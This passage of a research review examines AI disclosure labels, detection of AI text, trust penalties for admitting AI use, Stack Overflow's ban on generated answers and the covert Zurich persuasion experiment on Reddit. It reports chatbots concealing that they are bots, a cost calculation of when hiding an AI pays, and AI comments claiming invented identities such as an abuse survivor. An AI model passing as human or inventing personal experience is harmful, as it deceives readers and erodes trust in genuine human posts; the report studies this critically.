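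| Study | What people thought without an AI notice | Effect of identifying the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 98% knew it was an AI | None detected |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 39% thought human, 31% thought AI | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | At least 45% thought human, at least 21% suspected AI | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human, after removal of those with doubts | Persuasion fell by nearly half |

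Prior knowledge can't fully explain why identity notices failed, because in two of these studies many people believed that a human was responsible, and this made no detectable difference. But given Ballot and colleagues' result, we can't safely claim that identifying an AI never weakens its influence. Readers of a home-repair forum, who are about to spend their own money, may care about the source as much as they do when their health is at stake.

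### Forums where readers assume a human

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, came closest to testing a label in a forum. They put people into groups of four or five for ten-minute text discussions about using AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot called Alex three times added an argument that nobody had raised. The second of their two experiments, with 2,611 participants, varied whether Alex's name identified it as an AI and whether it appeared as a moderator or an ordinary participant.

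The AI label made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people expressed. Groups averaged 15.4 arguments without a bot, 17.4 with an unlabelled bot moderator, and 16.6 when the bot was labelled "AI Moderator". The experiment was too imprecise to show whether the label caused the difference between the last two groups.

When Alex appeared as an ordinary participant in that experiment, it had no detectable effect on individual contributions, with or without the label. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a label weakens an AI's influence in the arrangement most like a forum. Alex also introduced every argument with "Have you considered", at fixed times, so some people may have guessed that it was a bot. People can also raise more arguments without changing their minds.

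Labels on images have had clearer effects. Wittenberg and colleagues showed people social media posts containing AI-generated pictures. In two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels also made people slightly less willing to share the posts.

Labels probably work better on images than on text because images provide a different kind of evidence. A photograph of a flooded street supports the claim that the street flooded only if someone was there to take it, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. The experiments on text mostly used arguments like this, built from facts that a reader could in principle check.

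Forum advice often persuades because the writer seems to be speaking from experience. Suppose the reply to the homeowner includes the sentence "I put one in my 1930s house and we've been warm for two winters". If a model invented that experience, identifying the author as an AI should remove most of the sentence's value, while an explanation of how to calculate radiator sizes would lose much less. None of these experiments tested invented experience, so they may underestimate how much a label could weaken an AI's influence on a forum.

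The experiments also didn't test a label on a reply from a member whom readers already know and trust. The member's reputation might protect the advice, because readers assume the member checked it, or it might make the label more damaging, because they feel let down. An intent disclosure would also need a different form here, since the person who pastes the text has motives that the chatbot's instructions don't reveal. The nearest equivalent is a declaration of interest, such as "I install these pumps for a living", which would help the homeowner whether a person or a chatbot wrote the rest.

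Researchers could test much of this with a realistic forum thread in which a model wrote one reply. They would randomly add a label to that reply, vary whether the reply relies on facts or personal experience, and ask readers which pump they would choose. The study would need many participants. With roughly 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out effects of more than about two points. Ruling out effects of more than one point would take about four times as many people.

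An experiment on a single thread would still miss how a labelling rule affects unlabelled replies. If readers learn that AI replies should be labelled, they may trust unlabelled ones more, including AI replies from members who ignore the rule. The rule could then make undisclosed AI text more persuasive than it was before. To test this, researchers would have to vary the share of AI replies that are labelled and measure how readers treat the unlabelled ones.

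## Experiments on trust, sales and the cost of admitting AI use

Recent experiments suggest that readers mostly can't spot AI text for themselves, so a label could tell them something new, but they would struggle to catch anyone who hid their AI use. Other experiments have measured what people and companies lose by admitting that they used AI, and the losses are often large enough to give them a reason to hide it.

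### Whether people can tell unaided

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues put 786 people into groups of three for live text conversations. The groups worked on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Many groups included one or two AI agents designed to pass as ordinary teammates, and the researchers didn't tell participants that an AI might be present. Afterwards, participants judged whether each of their two teammates was a human or an AI, or said they weren't sure.

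Participants correctly identified 31.7% of the AI agents and took just over half of them for humans. They also mistook 27.6% of the real humans for AI. The gap between 31.7% and 27.6% is small enough that everyone could have been guessing. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy did no better. Yan and colleagues looked for individuals with a talent for the task and found none, but each person made only two judgements, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

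The conversations did contain clues. In groups with two humans and one AI, a statistical model using the wording and timing of the messages identified the AI 95.3% of the time, and it was just as accurate without the timing. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants instead suspected teammates who replied quickly, repeated themselves or sounded scripted. Quick replies were a particularly poor clue, because in the full data slower replies were, if anything, a sign of an AI.

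A forum couldn't expect the same accuracy from this model, because the researchers built and tested it on the same kind of agents doing the same tasks, and it could use a whole conversation. Human readers might also do better than these participants if someone warned them to look out for AI.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested text closer to what a human relay posts. They showed 69 people, most of them with doctorates and nearly all familiar with language models, three versions of machine-learning abstracts: one written by a human, one edited by a model, and one written by a model from the full paper. Participants who had to guess couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident in their answers. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small and already dated by 2026, so a better model probably wouldn't have made the task easier.

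On the home-repair forum, then, readers will usually mistake a pasted AI answer for the member's own work, and they will suspect some members who wrote their own answers. A rule that relies on readers to report undisclosed AI text would miss many violations and produce many false accusations.

### What admitting AI use does to trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who admits to using AI. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds, and in every one, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, and that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Ober also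 reports that investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed it. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a rule that makes everyone disclose would not by itself prevent the loss of trust. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

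On her blog, the academic Glessmer (2025) quotes the paper's finding that people trust someone who uses AI even less than they trust an AI doing the same task alone. If this is also true on forums, a member who labels a pasted AI answer may seem less trustworthy than a bot that labels the same answer.

Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because people still expect human effort and see AI use as a departure from how someone ought to do their job. They tested this explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) with 94 people who imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter dismissing a coworker. When the screen showed that the managing director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, average trust fell from 2.81 to 2.38. Participants also saw the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. A second experiment found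 the same pattern.

The study had only 94 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Most people would also expect a manager to put personal effort into a dismissal letter, and the penalty might be smaller for a forum member who used AI to answer a question about radiator sizes. The researchers also expect the penalty to shrink if AI use becomes routine.

Large institutions may lose less trust than individuals when they disclose AI use. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, humans had written all the posts, so only the labels varied. Labels stating that AI had generated or edited the posts lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the "edited" label did no better than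 the "generated" one. But the researchers conclude that disclosing AI use at the start did little harm to trust in the CDC itself.

Another group saw no label. After reading all four posts, these participants learned that, according to news reports, the CDC was using AI for such messages and choosing not to say so. They rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than people who had seen a label from the start. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that being exposed by someone else damages trust more than disclosing AI use does.

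Labels also seemed to make the posts slightly less useful. In Long and colleagues' statistical model, a label reduced the odds of answering a question about the content correctly by about 17%. Participants answered roughly 79% of the questions correctly overall, so this is a drop of about three percentage points. Long and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that people who saw a label knew 17% less of the content.

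People may get little credit for checking an AI's work. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice that researchers attributed to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the AI's advice as less empathic and less reliable than the human's, by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and rated the joint advice no higher than the AI's. A forum member who carefully checks a chatbot's answer and discloses its source could therefore lose as much trust as one who discloses it without checking.

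In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 news readers read articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and trust fell only with the detailed version. About two-thirds of the participants preferred detailed disclosures, so readers may ask for information that makes them trust an article less. The sample was too small to show that a one-line disclosure doesn't reduce trust. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants in which a plain "AI-generated" label cut trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points.

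*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's role in advertisements had a positive effect on consumers, based on a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. This may be because consumers don't expect much personal effort from an advertisement. But investors in Schilke and Reimann's research penalised a firm for the same kind of disclosure, so advertisers can't count on a favourable reaction.

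### Sales, cooperation and feeling heard

The most striking evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), an experiment that predates ChatGPT. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

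*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the customers came from a financial services company. Some of them learned about the chatbot only after the conversation or after they had bought something. Later disclosure hurt sales less, so a company would prefer it. But a notice after the sale can't inform the customer's decision, and it would come too late for Article 50.

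The 80% figure probably overstates how much disclosure reduces sales today. The calls followed a rigid structure, and few customers in 2019 had spoken to a capable chatbot. Luo and colleagues found that the drop was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now.

A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a Chinese freight platform's automated dispatcher. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and responding to a call is a smaller commitment than buying a financial product. Drivers looking for work also have a reason to stay on the line. The paper appeared in 2026, but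 UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* described its results in September 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react to the latest voice systems.

Xu and colleagues also gave some of the chatbots interjections and filler words, such as "um". These made drivers 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order, and the benefit was similar when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. A company could therefore comply with a disclosure rule and recover much of the lost business by adding such words. Most disclosure laws would allow this, even though the words' only purpose is to make a machine seem human.

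Telling customers that they are talking to an AI can cost a business a lot of money, even though identity notices rarely change how far an AI shifts people's opinions. A customer can cut a sales call short, and disclosure made the calls in Luo and colleagues' experiment much shorter. Buying also requires more trust than agreeing with an argument, because the customer depends on the seller after the call ends.

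Disclosure can also make people less willing to cooperate with a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people interact repeatedly with a human or a bot and told them different things about their partner. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know they were bots. Participants who knew their partner was a bot stayed biased against it even after it had repeatedly cooperated with them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help desks run by bots might work faster if the bots could pose as humans. If so, disclosure would also disadvantage customers by slowing the help they get.

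Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect on emotional support, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. People received a reply from a human or an AI, with or without an accurate label. The AI's replies generally made them feel more heard, but this advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

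*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers labelled them at random. People gave higher empathy ratings to the replies labelled as human, but those ratings were lower the more they suspected that an AI had edited the replies. So someone who writes their own message of sympathy might get less credit if the reader wonders whether a chatbot helped.

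### Labels on true and false posts

In an experiment in China, AI labels made people doubt true posts more than false ones. Lower trust could be useful if the effect were the reverse. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on accurate science articles and four on rumours that those articles debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red label stating that software had detected it as AI-generated.

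The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones, apparently by about 0.7 points based on the published statistics. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes valid explanations less credible.

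The label may simply have made participants less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in an earlier test found credible and false posts that those people doubted, so less confident participants would have rated both kinds closer to the middle of the scale. The label would still have made it harder to tell true from false, but not because people trust whatever a machine writes.

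The number of participants was adequate, but eight posts on two subjects are a small sample of what people read online. The posts also had no usernames, likes or comments, which readers normally use to judge a source. The researchers note that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West, and the experiment took place more than a year before China's labelling rules made such labels common. In the news experiments that UVA Darden describes, labels reduced trust in both true and false stories. The evidence is too limited for regulators to assume that labels generally make false posts more believable, but neither result suggests that labels help readers tell which posts are true.

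### When it pays to conceal an AI

A business that loses sales by disclosing its use of AI has a financial incentive not to disclose it. Suppose 8% of customers buy something when they think a company's chatbot is human, and the company earns $50 from each sale. The chatbot earns an average of $4.00 per conversation. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the average falls to $0.80, so the company earns $3.20 more per conversation by hiding the AI.

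Suppose the company also risks a fine of $2,500 per conversation, the maximum per violation under the California law that prosecutors could use against undisclosed bots. Concealment is profitable on average as long as the chance of a fine is below $3.20 divided by $2,500, which is about 0.13%, or one conversation in 781.

This calculation assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, that a court counts every conversation as a separate violation, and that it imposes the maximum fine each time. It leaves out legal fees and lost trust. The table shows how the break-even chance changes if the company also loses $1,500 in future business for each conversation that leads to a fine, or if disclosure cuts sales by only 11%. (The 11% borrows the drop in responses among the truck drivers and treats it as a drop in sales.)

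| Scenario | Gain from hiding the AI, per conversation | Cost if caught | Concealment pays if the chance is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine only | $3.20 | $2,500 | 0.13% (1 in 781) |
| Fine and lost business | $3.20 | $4,000 | 0.08% (1 in 1,250) |
| Fine only, smaller drop in sales | $0.44 | $2,500 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,700) |

These chances of a fine look low enough for a regulator to exceed easily. A company with 100,000 such conversations a year would earn an extra $320,000 by hiding its AI, and 128 maximum fines would cancel that out. But with no known enforcement of California's bot law, a company could reasonably treat the chance of a fine as close to zero. Regular inspections of chat windows would raise that chance cheaply.

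Without fines, the main deterrent is the loss of trust after exposure. A single news report can damage a company's reputation with all its customers at once. If exposure would cost this company $1 million in future business, hiding the AI would be profitable unless the yearly chance of exposure was above 32%. A well-known brand would lose more, while a company that can easily change its name might lose almost nothing.

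A forum member who pastes in a chatbot's answer has a similar choice, with reputation at stake instead of money. Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that disclosure may be the better policy because exposure reduces trust more. But this depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers readers' trust by 16%, and exposure lowers it by 24%. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The chance is probably far lower than that on a forum where readers can't recognise AI text.

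The member may still feel that honesty is right, and someone who has spent years building a reputation may not want to risk it, though someone with a new account has much less to lose. Forums can encourage honesty by making undisclosed AI use more likely to be exposed. They can also make admitting AI use less damaging, as Schilke and Reimann recommend employers do by treating it as normal and legitimate. On a forum, this could mean judging a labelled answer by whether the member checked it.

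## Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

A forum that judges AI answers by whether someone has checked them needs enough people to check them. Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Stack Overflow's volunteers couldn't keep up with the checking, so the site banned all AI answers, including labelled ones.

Stack Overflow is the largest of 173 question-and-answer sites in the company-owned Stack Exchange network. Users vote on each other's answers, and those who earn enough reputation points can edit, close and delete posts. They also elect unpaid moderators, who can suspend accounts. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the site's conflict over AI through 2,070 messages and 14 interviews with users, moderators and staff. Contributors complained that newcomers were posting ChatGPT's answers with little checking in order to collect points quickly.

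ChatGPT's answers about code usually read well even when they were wrong. A poster could produce one in a few seconds, but a volunteer had to work through it, and perhaps run the code, to find an error. The ban let moderators delete generated answers without first proving them wrong, and on Stack Overflow they could immediately suspend the poster for 30 days. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company announced the ban as temporary, then left the decision to each site's volunteers.

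### The company's instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI text. Stack Exchange (2023) later published the instruction in full. Moderators could not rely on AI-text detectors, intuition, similarities between a user's answers, or behaviour such as posting unusually fast. The only acceptable evidence was a voluntary admission about the post in question or obvious copying, such as an answer that mentioned ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers.

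The ban stayed in place, but almost nobody was now at risk from it except people who were honest or careless. The instruction also meant that moderators again had to judge an answer's quality before they could act, which was work the ban had saved them.

The next day the company published a milder version, which asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence". It didn't reveal that, in effect, only a confession would meet this standard. Moderators weren't allowed to publish the details, so other users could easily think the moderators were overreacting.

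Moderators went on strike on 5 June. Four days later, more than 1,100 people had signed their open letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators, according to IT Brew. The company described the strikers as a small group, 22% of moderators, but Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, said the strikers included most of the busiest teams. DevClass, a news site for developers, reported that volunteers also shut down SmokeDetector, their tool for finding spam. Mithical said that spam then often stayed up for half an hour or more.

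AI was only one cause of the strike. Wu and colleagues also trace it to years of resentment, especially over the company's sudden removal of a well-known moderator in 2019. The company had also stopped publishing free copies of the network's content. One former moderator thought there would have been no strike if the AI problem had arrived in 2015, when volunteers still trusted the company.

### The dispute over evidence

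The company tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written themselves. The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of them, give or take six percentage points. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced the false positive rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. A commenter in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) said the sample had only 500 posts. Another critic said the company had apparently counted any score above 50% as positive, so a moderator who acted only on much higher scores would have made fewer mistakes.

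The company also compared each country's share of suspensions for AI use with its share of activity on the network. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions as its share of activity would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times, India 1.75 times and the United States 0.6 times. The company suspected that detectors were mistaking the English of non-native speakers for AI text. Moderators replied that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more. People who struggle with English have a good reason to let a model write their answers, so the ban could affect non-native speakers most even if moderators never made a mistake.

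The company's remaining argument was that there were too few AI answers to explain the number of suspensions. In June 2023 Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, estimated in *GPT on the platform* that Stack Overflow was receiving 70 to 100 AI answers a week. The suspension rate among frequent answerers had risen from about 0.4% to 6.6%. If each AI user posted three answers and moderators suspended them within three weeks, that many suspensions would require at least 330 AI answers a week. Beaudette concluded that many of the suspended users must have been innocent.

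This argument depends on how well the company could count AI answers. It used saved drafts, which show whether someone typed an answer gradually or pasted it in as a block, so it would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer or pasted it in pieces. Moderators may also have been working through a backlog from the winter. If so, suspensions could have exceeded the current number of AI answers even if no one was falsely accused.

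The moderators mostly responded by explaining their methods. They said that other users often ran a detector before reporting a post, but that moderators themselves looked at writing style and posting speed. The company told IT Brew that detector use had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had contributed little or nothing before. Contributors told Wu and colleagues that newcomers were posting most of the AI answers, which would also produce that pattern.

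The company made a good case against detectors but didn't show that moderators relied on them. The moderators had good reason to reject the assumption that they did, but their description of their methods doesn't show how often they accused innocent people. A fairer test would have given the moderators a mix of old human answers and known AI answers, along with each user's posting history, and counted their mistakes.

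### The settlement and the current rules

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August 2023, and the strike ended five days later. Under the interim policy Stack Exchange announced that month, moderators can act on one strong indicator of AI use or several weak ones. They don't have to file their reasons each time, but they must be able to give them if staff ask. The company also listed kinds of evidence it would not accept.

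All of these lists are secret. The company was willing to publish them, but moderators voted against it because publication would help people evade detection. That concern is reasonable, but secrecy makes it hard for suspended users to defend themselves and for outsiders to judge whether the indicators work. The Beijing court that restored Tang's post about driving lessons expected the platform to explain its decision, which would be hard to do with a secret list. Staff can at least review a moderator's reasons, which is better than having no check on a moderator's hunch.

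DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, an undated article written after the settlement, describes the 2022 ban as still in place. It cites a help page explaining that people come to Stack Overflow for human answers and could easily get an AI's answer elsewhere.

Most of the network requires disclosure instead of banning generated answers. In early 2024, Stack Exchange began requiring users by default to cite AI as the source of any answer it generates, while letting individual sites choose a ban. It also tested a banner on Stack Overflow that reminded people of the ban when they started writing an answer. Users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated, and the number of answers didn't change significantly. Some people probably hadn't known about the ban, though the drop in flags could also mean that people hid their AI use better.

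### What the ban did to the site

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, tried to measure the ban's effects. The researchers compared changes on Stack Overflow with changes over the same period on AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that the ban didn't cover, and treated the difference as the effect of the ban.

After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on the subreddit, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not detectably change. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and a further analysis suggested that fewer people contributed for the first time.

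The size of these effects is less clear. In the appendix to *Unraveling the Impact*, one robustness check puts the gain at 0.81 votes per answer, while an analysis that accounts for whether answers contain code puts it at 0.40. The same robustness check shows answer length rising by 0.37, which is less than one word if the figure is a plain word count, as the column heading suggests. The estimated fall in answers ranges from 0.08 per user per week in one analysis to 1.2 in another with a much smaller sample.

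The main difficulty is that the ban came only a few days after ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison also includes ChatGPT's effect. Comparing the two forums removes that effect only if ChatGPT changed both equally. That is doubtful, because many programmers began to ask chatbots the routine questions they used to post on Stack Overflow. DevClass found that users asked 22% to 26% fewer questions each month from April to July 2023 than a year earlier. If the easy questions disappeared first, the remaining ones would need longer and more complex answers with or without a ban. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) does link ChatGPT's release to longer questions and answers.

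The drop in first-time contributors has other possible causes. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow raised the wait between a new user's first posts from three minutes to 30, according to a company statement quoted by Ecker. The company argued that the longer wait couldn't explain the site's continuing decline, because it would have caused one sudden drop and then a return to the earlier trend. But even a single drop would affect a comparison of the periods before and after the ban.

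The rise in upvotes could partly reflect deletions. If moderators removed weak AI answers before the researchers collected their data, the remaining answers would have more votes on average even if nobody wrote better ones. Readers would still benefit from the moderators' work.

The researchers also checked their findings in Italy, which temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. This avoids the timing problem, because Italians had already been using ChatGPT for months. The results were in the same direction. But the Italian block removed access to ChatGPT, whereas Stack Overflow's users could still ask it for help and were only forbidden to post what it wrote. Programmers in Italy who couldn't consult ChatGPT had more reason to use Stack Overflow and less help writing answers.

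The researchers also surveyed 440 people recruited online, who imagined a forum that first allowed AI and then banned it. Participants rated how their answers would change on a scale from −2 (extreme decrease) to 2 (extreme increase). Half read that AI remained available on other platforms, as in the Stack Overflow case.

| What participants expected to change | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Effort put into the answer | +0.62 |
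| Friendliness | +0.38 |
| Depth of knowledge | +0.11 |

This is direct evidence only of what people expect they would do, since nobody wrote an answer. The researchers consider it direct evidence that a ban leads people to demonstrate their own expertise, to set themselves apart from AI. But each participant compared both policies, which may have hinted at the expected response. It is also unsurprising that people would put in more effort when they can't use a tool that saves effort, and more effort doesn't make their answers more accurate.

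The study makes it unlikely that the ban badly damaged the quality of the remaining answers. It can't show how much of the improvement or the lost activity came from the ban. It also can't show whether people obeyed the ban, because it didn't measure the share of answers that AI wrote.

### When a ban makes more sense than a label

A label shows where an answer came from, but volunteers still have to check whether the answer is right. Suppose each check takes ten minutes. Under the old limit of one answer every three minutes, a newcomer with a chatbot could post 20 answers in an hour and create more than three hours of work for other people. Labelling all 20 wouldn't reduce that work. Volunteers could decide to ignore labelled answers, but then the site would gain little by publishing them. Labelled answers could also earn reputation points, which give people power over other users' posts.

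Under a ban, moderators judge whether a model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. This saves time only if authorship is easier to judge, which is why the moderators cared so much about evidence. They could act quickly when one account had posted several suspicious answers. When the company accepted only confessions as evidence, the ban lost most of its practical advantage over a labelling rule.

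The ban also excludes answers from experts who ask a model, test the code and disclose the source, even though they have already done the checking. As models make fewer mistakes, the ban excludes more correct answers. Limits on how often people can post address the workload more directly and don't require anyone to identify AI text. In the example above, a 30-minute wait would reduce the newcomer's output to two answers an hour, which would take 20 minutes to check. But the wait also slows down honest newcomers, and a spammer can open more accounts.

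The company has since tried an experiment called Answer Assistant on three smaller sites in its network, according to DevClass. An AI's answer stays hidden until users with enough reputation have verified and edited it, and the site then publishes it under a bot's name. Participating sites can limit which questions the AI answers, for example to old ones that nobody has answered, which gives volunteers some control over their workload. Readers learn that an AI wrote the answer and that a person has checked it.

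## Reddit's covert AI experiment and its later bot labels

Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI comments for four months on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them. Stack Overflow's moderators, by contrast, knew that people were posting AI answers and argued with the company over how to prove it. Reddit has since begun to label bots and to check whether a person runs suspicious accounts. It still allows AI-written text unless a forum forbids it.

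### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, people post their opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI content and bots. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran 34 accounts there, which posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. None of the comments disclosed that a model had written them.

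*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft that the researchers later withdrew, describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without information from after 2023, and randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received another model's guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

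Many of the comments gave the writer an invented background. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 comments that the moderators had released, and found that 42.9% claimed a social, professional or personal identity for the writer.

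The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They also argued on Reddit that they hadn't technically broken the rule against bots, because a person had reviewed and posted each comment, according to 404 Media's report, as copied on Administrata. If so, they were closer to people posting AI-written text by hand than to operators of autonomous bots, though their draft calls the accounts "semi-automated".

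The researchers' review did nothing to prevent deception, since they approved first-person stories they knew were invented. It would not have met the European Commission's standard for review, which includes fact-checking.

### How it came to light

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university's answer and told users about the experiment on 26 April. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from general arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee.

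That committee had already expressed doubts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, but this advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The committee promised to review future experiments more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

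Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and said the company would send formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

These consequences were serious for academics, who answer to an employer and an ethics committee and have a reputation to protect. The consequences also came after the researchers wrote to the moderators and admitted what they had done. A company using the same method to promote heat pumps would have had no reason to do that.

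The harm also went beyond the people who had argued with the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Cornell University researcher Sara Gilbert asking whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, a real survivor of abuse who posts on the forum may face suspicion.

### Who noticed the accounts

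According to the Zurich draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Their silence is limited evidence that they suspected nothing, because the forum's Rule 3 may have discouraged public accusations. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure users that they could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking that rule. Some users may have kept their suspicions to themselves or reported them privately. If any reports reached the moderators, they didn't lead to the experiment's discovery.

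Reddit's software did better. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) and that nobody has explained why the other 13 weren't removed. The researchers attributed the removals to automated spam filters. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. But Lee said Reddit hadn't known about the experiment, so it seems to have removed the accounts without realising what they were for.

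It isn't clear how much these removals protected anyone, because Reddit hasn't said how many comments each account had posted before it was removed. The accounts posted an average of 52 comments each, so a late removal would have prevented few conversations. The removals also don't show that Reddit can recognise AI text, since spam filters can act on an account's behaviour without checking whether AI wrote its comments.

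The AI comments may have had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93.3% disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 74.8% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human ones from the same threads, so some of the difference could come from the topics or how each study classified comments. A detector that treated citations and disagreement as signs of AI would also flag many of the forum's most diligent members.

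Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that platforms can't rely on disclosure rules alone and call for independent audits of how AI systems establish credibility. But an auditor would first have to find the covert accounts, which the forum's moderators had been unable to do.

### What the persuasion figures show

The draft's headline result is that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

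| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The experiment gives little evidence that personal profiles made the AI more persuasive. The personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones, and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. Profiling people without their consent was still wrong.

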